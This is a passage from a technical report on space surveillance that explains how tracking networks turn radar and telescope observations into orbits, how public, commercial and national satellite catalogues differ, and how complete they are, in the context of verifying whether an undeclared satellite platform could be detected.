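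In 1996, the network's sensor sites together correctly matched at least 90 per cent of observations to catalogued objects. A central facility verified those matches and searched the catalogue more thoroughly for the rest, about 94 per cent of which turned out to be known objects. Out of 1,000 observations, the sites therefore matched roughly 900 correctly and the central facility matched another 94, leaving 6 as uncorrelated tracks.

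In 2009, the US network was collecting about 100,000 uncorrelated tracks a year, according to The Space Review's *The numbers game*. Some came from software errors or from sites using an outdated copy of the catalogue, but the most common source was debris smaller than 10 cm, which one sensor might detect once without collecting enough data for another to follow up. A known satellite can also produce uncorrelated tracks after a manoeuvre takes it off its predicted path.

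The reference platform's first tracks would go into the same pile of unexplained tracks, but its strong echo would make them stand out, and suitable radars would detect the platform again on later passes. Analysts would therefore have good reason to investigate its tracks first.

### Turning tracks into an orbit

Analysts can compute a rough orbit from one long radar track, like those Space Fence collects. When the tracks are short, or each is only a single position, analysts have to combine several without knowing in advance which ones come from the same object.

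One way to link uncorrelated tracks is to test every pair. Given two positions and the time between them, a computer can find an orbit that passes through both by solving Lambert's problem. If the sightings are a day apart, the satellite might have circled the Earth 14 or 15 times in between, so one pair can yield more than one candidate orbit. The program then predicts where an object on each candidate orbit would have been at the times of the other uncorrelated tracks. As it checks these tracks, it finds more and more that match if the pairing is correct, and usually none if it is false.

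The number of pairs grows quickly, since n positions make n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 positions. The Navy's program for this task originally took several days to process five days of data. In 1996, a new version running on 11 workstations could process 30 days of data in about half a day. The Navy kept uncorrelated tracks for up to 30 days for low orbits and 60 days for high ones, after which predictions were too poor for analysts to have much chance of a correct match.

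Once several tracks appear to belong together, analysts refine the orbit by least squares. The computer adjusts the orbital elements, and usually a drag term, to make this sum as small as possible:

S = Σ [(observed − predicted) ÷ σ]²

Each term is the gap between a measurement and the orbit's prediction, divided by σ, the measurement's expected error, so that precise sensors count for more. Observations from different parts of the orbit help most, because a short track covers only a small arc that many slightly different orbits fit almost equally well.

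Small errors in a first orbit grow quickly. A satellite in a slightly higher orbit takes slightly longer to go round, and for a nearly circular orbit the resulting error along its path is

error per circuit ≈ 3π × error in the semi-major axis

At an altitude of 600 km, an error of 1 km in the semi-major axis puts the predicted position 9.4 km off after one orbit and about 140 km off after a day. The object would then arrive about 18 seconds early or late. Operators therefore send the first estimate of a new object's orbit to other sensors quickly, while it is still accurate enough for those sensors to find the object.

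### Launch, number and name

For a newly launched satellite, analysts usually know roughly where to look before any radar has tracked it. US missile-warning satellites detect the heat of the rocket and measure its launch point and heading. Ignoring the Earth's rotation, these give the inclination of the orbit:

cos(inclination) = cos(latitude) × sin(heading)

A rocket from Vandenberg in California, at 34.7 degrees north, has to head about 10 degrees west of south to reach the 98-degree inclination of a sun-synchronous orbit. Analysts alert the sensors beneath the new orbit's path, and each one that tracks the object helps refine its orbital elements. Determining a first orbit typically takes one to several hours. A satellite bound for geostationary orbit takes longer, because its orbit changes with every large burn and the sensors have to find it again.

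When an object has no known launch, analysts calculate its orbit backwards, sometimes through decades, to look for a launch or break-up that could have produced it. The Space Review explained in 2009 that the US military did not enter an object in the official catalogue until it had identified the launching state, which may be liable for damage under the Liability Convention of 1972. Until then the object remained an "analyst object", with a provisional number and an orbit that operators could keep updating. There were several thousand of these at the time, and their orbits were not public. CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* (2026) still lists analyst satellites separately from the main catalogue.

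The reference platform could become an analyst object if its owner released it unannounced during another mission, but analysts would have a good chance of tracing it if they found it soon after release. The Navy had a program for break-ups that calculated the fragments' orbits backwards to find when their positions came together. The same approach can show when one satellite left another, but every later manoeuvre that sensors miss makes the calculation less reliable.

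A catalogued object gets two identifiers. The catalogue number is a running count, and Sputnik 1 is number 2 because the rocket body that carried it was catalogued first. The international designator records the launch, so 2014-028E is the fifth piece from the 28th launch of 2014. The US military originally reserved catalogue numbers 70,000 to 79,999 for first orbits awaiting cataloguing, the 80,000s mainly for analyst objects and the 90,000s for uncorrelated tracks.

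Five-digit catalogue numbers ran out on 11 July 2026. New objects are now numbered from 100,000 upwards, and the numbers had reached 101,400 by mid-November. The traditional format for element sets, two lines of text with fixed columns, has room for only five digits in the catalogue number, so CelesTrak does not offer the new objects in that format and tells users to switch formats. An amateur with old software could miss a newly launched satellite even though its orbit was public.

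### How quickly a published orbit goes out of date

Most users of the public catalogue compute positions with a model called SGP4 (Simplified General Perturbations 4). The numbers in an element set are averages, with the small wobbles of each circuit smoothed out. SGP4 calculates how the averages drift because of the Earth's uneven shape, adds the wobbles back and represents drag with a single number, B*. Its formulas give the position at the requested time directly, whereas numerical models step through the orbit, adding up forces. In 1996, formula-based models were 10 to 100 times faster, which made it possible to maintain the catalogue on the computers of the day.

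That speed reduced accuracy. NASA (2026) explains in its handbook on avoiding collisions that the element-set catalogue was designed to let sensors find objects again, partly so that the military could distinguish satellites from incoming missiles. NASA advises against using element sets to assess collisions. The US military maintains a second catalogue for that purpose, computed with numerical models, which includes the uncertainty of each orbit.

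Jankovic (2026), in *How long can you trust a Starlink TLE?*, measured how quickly public two-line element sets (TLEs) lose accuracy. The study covered 501 Starlink satellites during April 2026, 167 from each of three altitude bands, around 540, 550 and 560 km. Jankovic used SGP4 to predict a satellite's position from one element set about six hours, one day, three days or seven days ahead, then compared the result with a newer element set from that time. Over 24,641 such comparisons, the median error was 0.94 km at six hours, 11.7 km at three days and 38.5 km at seven days.

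Jankovic fitted the errors with curves of the form error = A × tᵏ, where t is in hours. The last two columns of this table show values calculated from those curves.

| Altitude | Starlink generation | A (km) | k | Error after 1 day | Error after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 km | v1.0 and v1.5 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 2.7 km | 14 km |
| 550 km | v1.0 and v1.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.5 km | 11 km |
| 550 km | v2 mini | 0.049 | 1.44 | 4.8 km | 78 km |
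| 560 km | v1.0 and v1.5 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 2.3 km | 12 km |
| 560 km | v2 mini | 0.073 | 1.32 | 4.8 km | 63 km |

The curves are approximate. At seven days, the measured median for v2 mini satellites at 550 km was 102 km, compared with a fitted value of 78 km. But within this narrow range of altitudes, the type of satellite clearly mattered more than its altitude. A constant error in the satellite's rate of travel would give k = 1, while a constant force missing from the model would give k = 2. Jankovic attributes the v2 mini's higher values to drag that is larger and more variable than the published B* reflects. The reference platform would fly higher, in thinner air, but it has a large area for its mass. Its predictions could therefore also lose accuracy quickly if its panels met the air face-on.

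Nearly all of the error lies along the satellite's path. Errors to the side and in height were about a hundred times smaller, so a satellite whose predicted position is off by 38.5 km arrives about five seconds early or late on almost the right track. A camera with a reasonably wide field can allow for that by starting its exposure early. A narrow radar beam has to search along the track, because 38.5 km can span about 2 degrees of sky at a range of 1,000 km.

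These results describe satellites that were not visibly manoeuvring. If a satellite's semi-major axis jumped by more than 100 m between consecutive element sets, Jankovic treated the jump as a manoeuvre and discarded every pair that spanned it. That removed 19 per cent of all candidate pairs, and 46 per cent of the seven-day pairs at 560 km. Low thrust that changed the axis by less than 100 m between element sets would have passed the filter. A week-old element set for a satellite that manoeuvres freely will often be considerably less accurate than the medians suggest.

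The comparison also cannot reliably measure very small errors, because the newer element set is itself an estimate. Jankovic puts the resulting uncertainty at about 1 km, so the six-hour result is weak evidence of how accurate SGP4 is over such a short time. A more detailed physical model, started from the same public data, did worse, with a median error of 76 km at seven days, twice that of SGP4. Part of the reason is that the test favoured SGP4, which had produced both the starting position and the position used as truth.

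Better measurements can give much more accurate orbits. LeoLabs reports that its orbits differ from reference data by 24 m and are available about two minutes after a radar pass. The 24 m figure is the company's own and applies to estimates of current positions, whereas Jankovic measured the accuracy of predictions. It still suggests that a paying customer can know a satellite's orbit far more precisely than someone using public element sets.

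### Keeping custody

Custody means observing an object often enough to find and recognise it again. If operators go too long without a matched track, they can no longer connect new observations to the old orbit, and the object becomes "lost". Schumacher points out that sensors may still be detecting a lost object. Its tracks join the uncorrelated ones because nobody can tell that they belong to it.

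Delays in updating element sets can cause further delays. While sensor sites wait for new sets, they match fewer of their observations to known objects and pass more of them to the central facility, which then takes longer to issue the next update. In March 1989 a solar storm disturbed so many orbits at once that it threatened the integrity of the whole catalogue.

Most of the sensors were not built solely for cataloguing, according to NASA's handbook, so the military sends each site a list of objects sorted by priority. The site then decides which objects it can track, given its chance of detecting them and its other duties. Military needs and human spaceflight get preference. The reference platform would be easy to keep on such a list because it is large, and an unidentified satellite of that size would probably get a high priority.

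The Space Force's main software for this work is now ATLAS, the Advanced Tracking and Launch Analysis System, which it accepted for operations in late September 2025. Operators in the 18th Space Defense Squadron in California use it to match observations, maintain the catalogue, plan what the sensors track, and detect manoeuvres. Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that in about six months they used it to process more than 120 launches and 474 re-entries, catalogue 1,883 objects, and generate 22.4 million element sets. That is about 123,000 element sets a day. The Space Force plans to retire the older system, SPADOC, which had increasingly struggled to keep up with demand.

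In 1996 the Navy's computers updated about 98.5 per cent of orbits automatically, leaving analysts to examine about 140 of the 9,500 by hand each day. Schumacher thought the system could absorb constellations of several thousand satellites if they arrived in batches of at most a few hundred, a few weeks apart. During ATLAS's first six months, there was a launch to process every day and a half. These figures show that operators can produce orbits quickly, but not how often an object has the right name.

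### Telling apart satellites launched together

Satellites are hardest to identify when one rocket releases dozens of small ones. Radar tracking may give analysts a good orbit for each one without showing which is which. There are n! ways to match n names to n objects, which is 3,628,800 for ten objects and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Release times and directions rule out most of these matches, but NASA says identification often takes weeks to months and sometimes never succeeds. If analysts match a name to the wrong object, a collision warning can go to the wrong operator.

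Owners can have trouble too. Klotz reported in *SpaceX Rideshare Mission Spawned 12 Orphan Cubesats* that 12 spacecraft from SpaceX's first dedicated rideshare mission for small satellites were still unclaimed more than nine months later.

Commercial trackers have made the process faster. LeoLabs (2026) reported in January that it had independently catalogued dozens of payloads from complex rideshare missions within seven days of launch. The company identifies payloads by comparing its tracks with the planned deployment sequence (LeoLabs, *Launch and Early Operations Service for Mission Assurance*, 2026). Operators can also contribute data. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the satellite operator AST SpaceMobile worked with LeoLabs and Kayhan Space to supply the 18th Space Defense Squadron with data on five satellites launched together in September 2024.

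These methods depend on cooperation, and the owner of an undeclared platform could withhold the deployment plan or supply a false one. Counting objects is harder to defeat. If a launch provider announces 20 satellites and radars find 21 large objects plus the rocket stage, analysts have an anomaly to investigate even before they identify any of the satellites. Once unfolded to 70 m, the reference platform could not pass for a small satellite, but it could more easily pass for another member of a fleet with the same design if the owner included it in the announced number.

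### Kosmos 2499

An extra object attracts less attention if analysts expect the launch to leave debris. In December 2013 a Russian Rockot rocket launched what Russia announced as three military communications satellites. US analysts catalogued the three satellites and the rocket's Briz-KM upper stage within hours, and a fifth piece, Object E, six days later. According to The Space Review's *Dancing in the dark redux*, the public catalogue renamed Object E as debris from the Briz-KM at the end of January. In May, observers learned from a Russian filing with the United Nations that the launch had carried a fourth satellite, Kosmos 2491. The catalogue kept the debris label until about the start of August.

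After a second Rockot launch on 23 May 2014, Russia again announced three satellites, and US analysts again catalogued a fifth piece as Object E. Observers who studied its published orbit found that it had manoeuvred between 29 and 31 May, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-2499*. Over the summer it lowered its orbit substantially, which made its orbital plane rotate until it lined up with that of the Briz-KM stage. In November it came within about a kilometre of the stage.

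Kosmos 2499 was first catalogued under the neutral label "Object E", according to The Space Review's detailed chronology, although popular accounts often say it was listed as debris from the start. By 30 September, months after its first manoeuvres, the catalogue had relabelled it Briz-KM debris. The label went back to "Object E" two days later and became Kosmos 2499 on 22 October. Russia had registered the object with the United Nations as an active satellite ten weeks earlier, on 12 August.

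The label was wrong, but the published orbits were good enough for hobbyists to spot the manoeuvres and predict the meeting with the rocket stage. An orbit is computed from positions, which alone can't show whether an object is a satellite, a rocket stage or a fragment. Analysts need other evidence, such as size and shape. The Space Review says this evidence was often held by separate organisations or came from sources outside the military's trusted network. Some sensors also required an object's identity as an input before they could collect the data that would help identify it.

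Analysts could tell that Kosmos 2499 was not debris because it fired thrusters. The reference platform is far too large for them to dismiss as a fragment, but if its owner passed it off as a communications satellite, they could not detect the false label from routine manoeuvres or an accurate orbit.

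## Public, commercial and national catalogues: who knows what

Hobbyists could follow Kosmos 2499 because the Space Force published its orbit. It withholds the orbits of hundreds of other satellites, so whether a satellite is "known" depends on which catalogues include it and who can access them.

### The public catalogue in numbers

The Space Force releases its catalogue through the Space-Track website, which requires users to register. Many people get the same data from CelesTrak, a non-profit site that T. S. Kelso, a retired US Air Force colonel, started as a dial-up bulletin board in 1985. On 15 November 2026, CelesTrak counted 35,211 catalogued objects in Earth orbit:

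| | Tracked | Restricted | Lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active satellites | 16,890 | 477 | 55 | 17,422 |
| Dead satellites | 2,830 | 66 | 42 | 2,938 |
| Rocket bodies | 2,221 | 64 | 23 | 2,308 |
| Debris | 10,388 | 211 | 1,935 | 12,534 |
| Unknown | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All objects | 32,337 | 818 | 2,056 | 35,211 |

"Tracked" objects are those with a recent public element set. Kelso (2020), in *A New Way to Obtain GP Data (aka TLEs)*, defines "lost" objects as those that should have public orbital data but for which CelesTrak has found none in the last 30 days. "Restricted" objects also lack public orbits, because the Space Force lists them but deliberately withholds their orbital data.

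CelesTrak labels a satellite "active" if it is fully or partly working, held in reserve, waiting to enter service as a spare or serving on an extended mission. The category also includes geodetic satellites, some of which are passive reflectors for laser measurements, so an active satellite may have no power or communications.

Of the 2,056 lost objects, 1,935 are debris. About 15 per cent of catalogued debris is lost, compared with 0.3 per cent of active satellites, and the sensors are unlikely to lose a large platform. By contrast, 477 of the 818 withheld objects are active satellites, or about one in every 37 active satellites in the catalogue.

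The withheld group also includes 275 rocket bodies and pieces of debris. The Space Force has reason to withhold these, since a rocket body's orbit can show roughly where it released its satellite.

Military constellations could enlarge the group quickly. Orbital Focus, an enthusiast's website that lists US government satellites, records two such launches in September 2026. One carried 23 satellites from Starshield, SpaceX's line for government customers. The other carried 17 satellites that probably belong to a military constellation, and the site bases their orbit on limited information from Space-Track. Some information is therefore sometimes available about a withheld orbit, but outsiders can't locate each of the 17 satellites from a rough orbit for the whole batch.

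### Why other counts are higher

Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, cites the European Space Agency's (ESA) figure of 44,964 catalogued objects, nearly 10,000 more than CelesTrak's total. ESA (2026) combined the US catalogue with a Russian one, and its count includes 11,087 "unidentified" objects that analysts cannot trace to a launch. CelesTrak keeps such objects out of its main table. Without them, ESA's figure falls to 33,877, close to CelesTrak's.

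The counts also have different dates. ESA listed 16,946 payloads, working and dead, at the end of 2025. CelesTrak's table has 20,360 active and dead satellites ten and a half months later. ESA recorded 4,409 new payloads and 1,117 payload re-entries during 2025, a net gain of about 3,300. Another year of similar growth would account for most of the difference. Huber's figure was nine months old when the paper appeared in October 2026.

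In July 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program* gave a much larger number, reporting that the Space Force tracks 60,000 objects. One likely explanation is that this figure includes objects no longer in orbit. By November 2026 the Space Force and its predecessors had assigned about 71,400 permanent catalogue numbers, and about half of those objects had burned up or left Earth orbit. In mid-2025 the total assigned would have been roughly 65,000, close to the magazine's figure.

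The 60,000 might instead include provisional objects. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects* (GCAT) has separate lists of the Space Force's analyst objects, some of which have permanent numbers. In 2020, Kelso expected Space Fence to raise the number of tracked objects well above the existing 26,000, perhaps tenfold.

CelesTrak now offers element sets for some analyst objects, usually without a name or launch designation. These objects could include an undeclared platform that nobody had traced to a launch. The list would then make its orbit public without identifying it.

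### Late and wrong orbits

The tracked column overstates what the public knows, because some published orbits are late or wrong. In *Expert Talk*, an address to a laboratory that develops space domain awareness tools, Kelso (2025) examined SpaceX's five most recent shared launches, which carried 29 to 131 payloads each. The first public orbits appeared 9 to 29 days after launch. The delay was seven days for the first 18 satellites of China's Qianfan constellation and almost a month for the second batch.

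According to Kelso, the 18th Space Defense Squadron says it checks new satellites for possible collisions while they are still analyst objects, but doesn't release their orbits until the data are good enough. An outside observer could therefore be unable to follow a new satellite for its first few weeks, even if nobody was trying to hide it.

Published orbits can also become inaccurate after a satellite manoeuvres. Two GPS satellites changed their orbits in early February 2025, and the squadron lost them for 17 and 20 days, even though the US military runs GPS and announces these manoeuvres in advance. The published positions were wrong by 2,785 km for one satellite and 1,001 km for the other. CelesTrak waits 30 days before calling an object lost, so both satellites could still have counted as tracked.

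Kelso also found 889 objects that the Space Force's catalogue did not identify as either payloads or rocket bodies. Of these, 227 had re-entered without anyone identifying them. CelesTrak's table has only nine unknown objects, partly because CelesTrak works with satellite operators and radio amateurs to identify them.

Kelso proposes using the orbits that operators already calculate for their own satellites. These include recent and planned manoeuvres, and there is no doubt about which satellite they describe. CelesTrak's *SupGP Statistics* lists orbits from such sources for 12,362 satellites in 2026, about 77 per cent of the active satellites with ordinary public orbits. Kelso was promoting CelesTrak's own service and chose examples that favoured it, but anyone can check the errors against the operators' data. His remedy does little to expose an undeclared platform, because it relies on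 owners to report their satellites' positions.

### LeoLabs and its customers

LeoLabs, which takes measurements with its own radars, has the largest commercial catalogue of objects in low Earth orbit. LeoLabs' *Space Domain Awareness* reports that it contains more than 26,000 objects, up from nearly 25,000 in December 2025. It includes almost every low-orbit object in the US public catalogue, so a customer could compare the two and investigate any differences.

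Paying customers also get more recent data than the public. LeoLabs says it observes objects of high interest more than 13 times a day, with an average gap of less than 4.8 hours. An undeclared platform would very likely become one of these objects once a customer asked about it. The company's customers include defence and intelligence agencies, which want this information about other countries' satellites.

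The US government is a major customer of LeoLabs. LeoLabs (2025) announced that the Department of Commerce and the Space Force's Joint Commercial Operations cell, which uses commercial tracking data, had jointly licensed its catalogue on 30 September 2025. LeoLabs supplies a government data library with its "full public catalog", radar observations, updated orbits and notices of manoeuvres. It said its US government contract awards for 2025 had reached $29.4 million by September.

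LeoLabs' measurements are therefore independent of the Space Force, but the company has a strong commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. The words "full public catalog" suggest that LeoLabs keeps some entries out of its standard product. LeoLabs might not give a foreign government or an international inspectorate asking about an American military satellite the same service it gives the Space Force asking about a Chinese one.

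### The American civil system

The US government has been trying since 2018 to move its public tracking service from the military to a civilian agency. A presidential order that year, Space Policy Directive 3, made the Department of Commerce responsible for the part of the military catalogue that can be released. The department's Office of Space Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which warns satellite operators of possible collisions.

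According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), TraCSS had 94 pilot organisations in December 2026, up from 35 in April. Together they operate more than 15,635 satellites. Fourteen governments also had accounts: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

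The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a government account covers satellites connected with that government's own country through the operator's headquarters, a licence or the United Nations register. The user can read the orbits those operators submit and the full collision warnings for their satellites. Norway could use its account to supervise Norwegian operators, but not to search for another country's undeclared platform.

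The public part of TraCSS is more useful for that purpose. *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), an April presentation by the Office of Space Commerce, promises open access, without an account, to a list of "all unclassified objects", their element sets and more precise orbits. It also promises access to the paths and manoeuvres that operators plan for their own satellites. The office makes exceptions for specific security or proprietary reasons, so both governments and companies may have grounds to withhold information.

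TraCSS still depends on the military catalogue. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Satellite Catalog (TraCSS Cat) Specification* (2026) lists the Defense Department as a source, along with NASA estimates and information that operators and governments volunteer. The military will keep producing the authoritative catalogue after TraCSS takes over the warnings. TraCSS can make released data easier to use, but it can't give the public the orbit of a military satellite if the Space Force withholds it.

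The system's future is also uncertain. In 2025 the White House proposed ending it and cutting the office's budget from $65 million to $10 million, arguing that private companies could do the work. Richard DalBello, who led the office under the previous administration, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the companies were not ready and that nobody had explained who would pay them. Seven trade associations, including one that represents companies selling tracking services, asked Congress to keep the system.

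The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the proposal, calling the work "inherently governmental", and provided $60 million (SpacePolicyOnline.com, *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA's TraCSS Space Traffic System*). But in August, Jewett (2026) reported that the system was still a pilot (*TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*). The dispute matters to people who don't own satellites because TraCSS is free, and a company that took over the work would have less reason to give them its catalogue.

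### European, Russian and Chinese networks

The European Union's Space Surveillance and Tracking programme, EU SST, pools radars and telescopes that its member states run, including France's GRAVES. It can therefore detect satellites without American help. It mainly provides warnings to satellite operators and governments, so the public benefits much less from this independence than the member states do.

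The Office of Space Commerce's *OSC & EUSST Study Opportunities for International SSA Information Sharing* describes a joint 2025 study by EU SST and TraCSS on what information they could share. A further study in 2026 dealt with exchanging operational information. The Office of Space Commerce wants closer coordination because separate centres can send operators conflicting warnings. But a disagreement between two networks is a useful clue for someone looking for an undeclared satellite. The two systems could share data and still reveal such disagreements if each also kept its own observations and conclusions.

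Russia's military network includes the Okno telescopes in Tajikistan and the Krona radar and telescope complex in the North Caucasus. The military doesn't publish its full catalogue, but some Russian data are available. ESA uses a catalogue that the Vimpel corporation maintains with the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, and GCAT includes objects from the same source.

The Vimpel data are much more useful for high orbits than for low ones. ESA counts 11,087 unidentified objects, only 45 of them in low orbit, and the Vimpel data probably account for most of the total. They would therefore be of little use for finding the reference platform at 600 km. If its owner put the same platform near the geostationary belt, the Russian data could show it even if it was missing from the US public catalogue.

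China has tracking radars, telescopes and ships, but it does not publish a comparable catalogue. In December 2021 it told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. China clearly monitors close approaches, but because Starlink orbits are public, the complaint does not show how much China relied on its own sensors. Chinese analysts may know the orbits of many American satellites whose positions are withheld from the public, but outside organisations cannot use that information in their planning unless China shares it.

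Networks outside the US military detect objects that the US public catalogue leaves out. According to ESA's record of break-ups, three satellites or rocket stages broke up in 2025. The US catalogue contained only two of the resulting fragments, while other networks and companies reported 79, though this is a small sample and the fragments were small.

### How hobbyists find withheld satellites

Amateur observers publish orbits that the Space Force withholds. They usually start with the launch. Officials warn pilots and sailors where rocket stages may fall, and observers can use these areas to work out the rocket's heading and then the orbit's inclination. The launch time determines which way the orbital plane faces. The observers still don't know where the satellite is along its orbit, so they watch a part of the sky that the plane crosses and wait for the satellite to pass.

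An observer who sees a likely object records the exact time and the object's position against the stars. Several observations, preferably from different places, give a rough orbit, which other observers refine on later nights. The group then shares an element set that anyone can put into ordinary tracking software. Satcat's *Frequently asked questions* lists the hobbyist Mike McCants as a source of supplementary element sets alongside the US government.

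The US Air Force launched the X-37B, a small uncrewed spaceplane, on its first flight on 22 April 2010 and kept its orbit secret. About four weeks later, two hobbyists, Greg Roberts in South Africa and Kevin Fetter in Canada, observed it. A third, Ted Molczan, also from Canada, calculated that it was about 400 km up in an orbit tilted 40 degrees to the equator. When the spaceplane changed its orbit that summer, the observers took about two weeks to find it again.

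The reference platform would be bright enough to see with the naked eye, though most observers would see it mainly in twilight. Some military satellites are designed to be hard to observe, so observers who can spot ordinary spacecraft may not be able to spot these.

Amateur coverage is uneven. CASTOR, an independent Canadian catalogue based on telescope observations, reports detecting 66.8 per cent of the known geostationary satellites and 75.4 per cent of orbiting rocket bodies, but only 2.08 per cent of debris. Its figures imply about 3,800 known payloads, so they predate most of today's large constellations. They still suggest that small telescopes are much better at finding large objects than fragments. A few volunteers can follow a spaceplane or a large reconnaissance satellite, but they would struggle to follow hundreds of withheld satellites that look alike and are launched in batches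 of about 20.

### Could an outside body rely on these catalogues?

An international inspectorate with no sensors of its own would depend on other people's catalogues, several of which use US military data. CelesTrak gets its general catalogue data from Space-Track, which publishes that data, TraCSS draws on the Defense Department, and ESA and GCAT both use US military data too. An orbit that appears in all four may therefore come from a single measurement.

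Space-Track stopped supplying fresh data from 21 to 24 August 2025, and CelesTrak had no replacement for the full catalogue. Users could cope with a gap that short, because element sets a few days old are usually still good enough to find a satellite. A cut-off lasting months would be far more serious. Operators could still share their own satellites' orbits, but undeclared platforms would be among the first objects that outsiders lost track of.

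The risk of such a cut-off shouldn't be exaggerated. Even as the White House proposed ending TraCSS, the Space Force said it remained "fully committed" to providing data for safe spaceflight. The US military also benefits from publishing, because collisions create debris that endangers its satellites. It has less reason to publish the orbit of any single satellite, which the Space Force can withhold while releasing the rest.

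How well an inspectorate could do without US military data depends on whose platform it is looking for. If the platform belonged to China or Russia, the Space Force would have little reason to keep its orbit secret, and LeoLabs sells tracking of such satellites. The inspectorate could probably get an orbit within about a month of launch, and sooner from a commercial supplier. For an American government platform in low orbit, the US catalogue might give only a name and launch date. Russian public data would be of little help at that altitude, and European or Chinese officials might know the orbit without sharing it. Amateur observers would be the inspectorate's most promising public source.

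For a platform in a high orbit, the inspectorate would have more alternatives, including the Vimpel data and companies with large telescope networks. In either case, it would do best to obtain observations from networks under at least two governments and secure access by contract or treaty before it needed to investigate a particular satellite. It should also ask for the original measurements, because a finished catalogue might omit sensitive objects.

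Huber's proposal for detecting nuclear weapons in orbit shows why a catalogue needs to be complete. Spacecraft would inspect Starlink satellites chosen from a catalogue of 7,852, under a negotiated agreement that Huber assumes would secure the owner's cooperation. If the owner had hidden warheads in five satellites, inspecting a random tenth of the fleet would give about a 37 per cent chance of catching the owner. The calculation also assumes that all five are in the catalogue, since inspectors would never select an unlisted satellite.

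## Completeness: how much the catalogues miss, and at what size

Inspectors who choose satellites from a catalogue, as in Huber's proposal, need to know what share of the real satellites it contains. This share, the catalogue's completeness, depends on the smallest size of object counted. ESA (2026) counted about 47,360 catalogued objects on 2 November and estimated, with a statistical model, that 68,450 objects larger than 10 cm were in orbit. The catalogues are therefore at most 69 per cent complete for objects of that size, and the US public catalogue alone, with 35,211 objects, would contain about half of them. ESA's model also gives an estimate of 1.5 million objects between 1 and 10 cm across, and including these lowers the catalogues' completeness to 3 per cent.

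A useful definition therefore specifies size and orbit:

completeness(s, h, i) = catalogued objects of size s, altitude h and inclination i ÷ all such objects in orbit

Whether a sensor can detect an object depends partly on the object's size and altitude. A catalogue can include almost every large satellite in low orbit and still miss most of the fist-sized fragments near the geostationary belt.

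Launch records provide a check on how many satellites and rocket stages the catalogues miss. ESA keeps a list of "asserted" objects, which must exist because of how a mission works, even if no surveillance network has reported them. One example is a rocket stage that releases its payload and re-enters before sensors have detected it repeatedly. ESA finds that catalogue counts of payloads and rocket bodies are close to the counts it would get from asserted objects alone, whereas catalogue counts of debris are almost certainly too low. The close match for payloads is good evidence that catalogues rarely miss declared satellites, but weaker evidence about undeclared ones, because a payload that nobody announced could be missing from the launch records too.

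### Searching a small area more deeply

Researchers can estimate how many objects a catalogue misses by searching a small part of the sky with a more sensitive instrument and looking up each detection in the catalogue. The share of detections at a given brightness that match catalogued objects is an estimate of the catalogue's completeness at that brightness.

Blake, Chote and colleagues (2020), in *DebrisWatch I*, surveyed the geosynchronous region with the 2.54 m Isaac Newton Telescope on La Palma. They observed 552 positions in 58 hours over eight nights in September 2018. Each image covered about as much sky as the full Moon. At each position they kept the telescope still relative to the ground, took seven 10-second exposures and counted only objects that appeared in at least two.

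The survey found 226 tracks, of which 129 had motion consistent with a roughly circular geosynchronous orbit. Of the tracks brighter than magnitude 15, 85 per cent matched an object in the public catalogue, compared with only 1 per cent of the fainter tracks. The sphere formula, with an albedo of 0.1, gives a diameter of about 1.2 m for an object of magnitude 15 at geosynchronous distance. That roughly agrees with the cut-off of 50 to 100 cm that Blake and colleagues give for the public catalogue at geostationary altitude. The reference platform, at magnitude 8.6, would be about 360 times as bright as an object of magnitude 15.

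A large unknown satellite would be among the 15 per cent of bright tracks that had no match. But the survey used the public catalogue, which omits the orbits of some military satellites, so the Space Force may have known many of these objects. Others could be fragments that looked large because they flashed. Of the unmatched tracks with usable brightness measurements, more than 45 per cent varied in brightness by over 4 magnitudes, a factor of 40, so any estimate of their size is very uncertain.

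Most of the objects fall into two groups by brightness. One group, mostly satellites and rocket stages, clusters around magnitude 12. The other, almost all uncatalogued, begins near magnitude 17 and continues to the telescope's limit at magnitude 21. Relatively few objects fall between the two groups, although the telescope could easily detect them. Because the catalogue's cut-off lies in this gap, a slightly fainter or brighter cut-off would hardly change the number of satellites it misses.

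In *DebrisWatch II*, Blake, Cooke and colleagues (2026) searched the same images again using blind stacking, which shifts successive images to match a guess at an object's motion and then combines them. If the guess is right, the object's light falls in the same place each time while the noise partly averages out. In a simulation with nine images, stacking and then adding up the light along the object's trail raised the signal from 0.29 to 2.59 times the noise.

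The new search reached about one magnitude fainter and found 25 more tracks, none of which matched the public catalogue. If the objects reflect a tenth of the light that hits them, the smallest are 5 to 10 cm across. The researchers also tried the method on images of the same regions from a 36 cm telescope assembled from off-the-shelf equipment. It recovered every object brighter than about magnitude 17.5 that the large telescope had found, as long as the object's speed was within the range searched. The reference platform would be about 3,600 times as bright as an object at that limit.

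These surveys count objects but don't produce usable orbits for most of them. The large telescope observed each object for less than four minutes, and the better of two methods for computing an orbit succeeded for only 38 per cent of the tracks. Observers would have to find the rest again before adding them to a catalogue.

### Fragments that networks report but the catalogue omits

Break-ups offer another way to test completeness, because several networks observe the same debris at about the same time. Blake and colleagues compare the number of fragments that survey teams reported after each event with the number in the public catalogue:

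| Object that broke up | Lowest and highest altitude | Fragments reported | Fragments in the public catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas V upper stage, August 2018 | 8,112 and 35,090 km | over 590 | 109 |
| Atlas V upper stage, March 2019 | 6,810 and 34,565 km | over 250 | 1 |
| Atlas V upper stage, April 2019 | 8,526 and 35,092 km | over 250 | 214 |
| Intelsat 33E, October 2024 | 35,773 and 35,797 km | over 500 | 36 |

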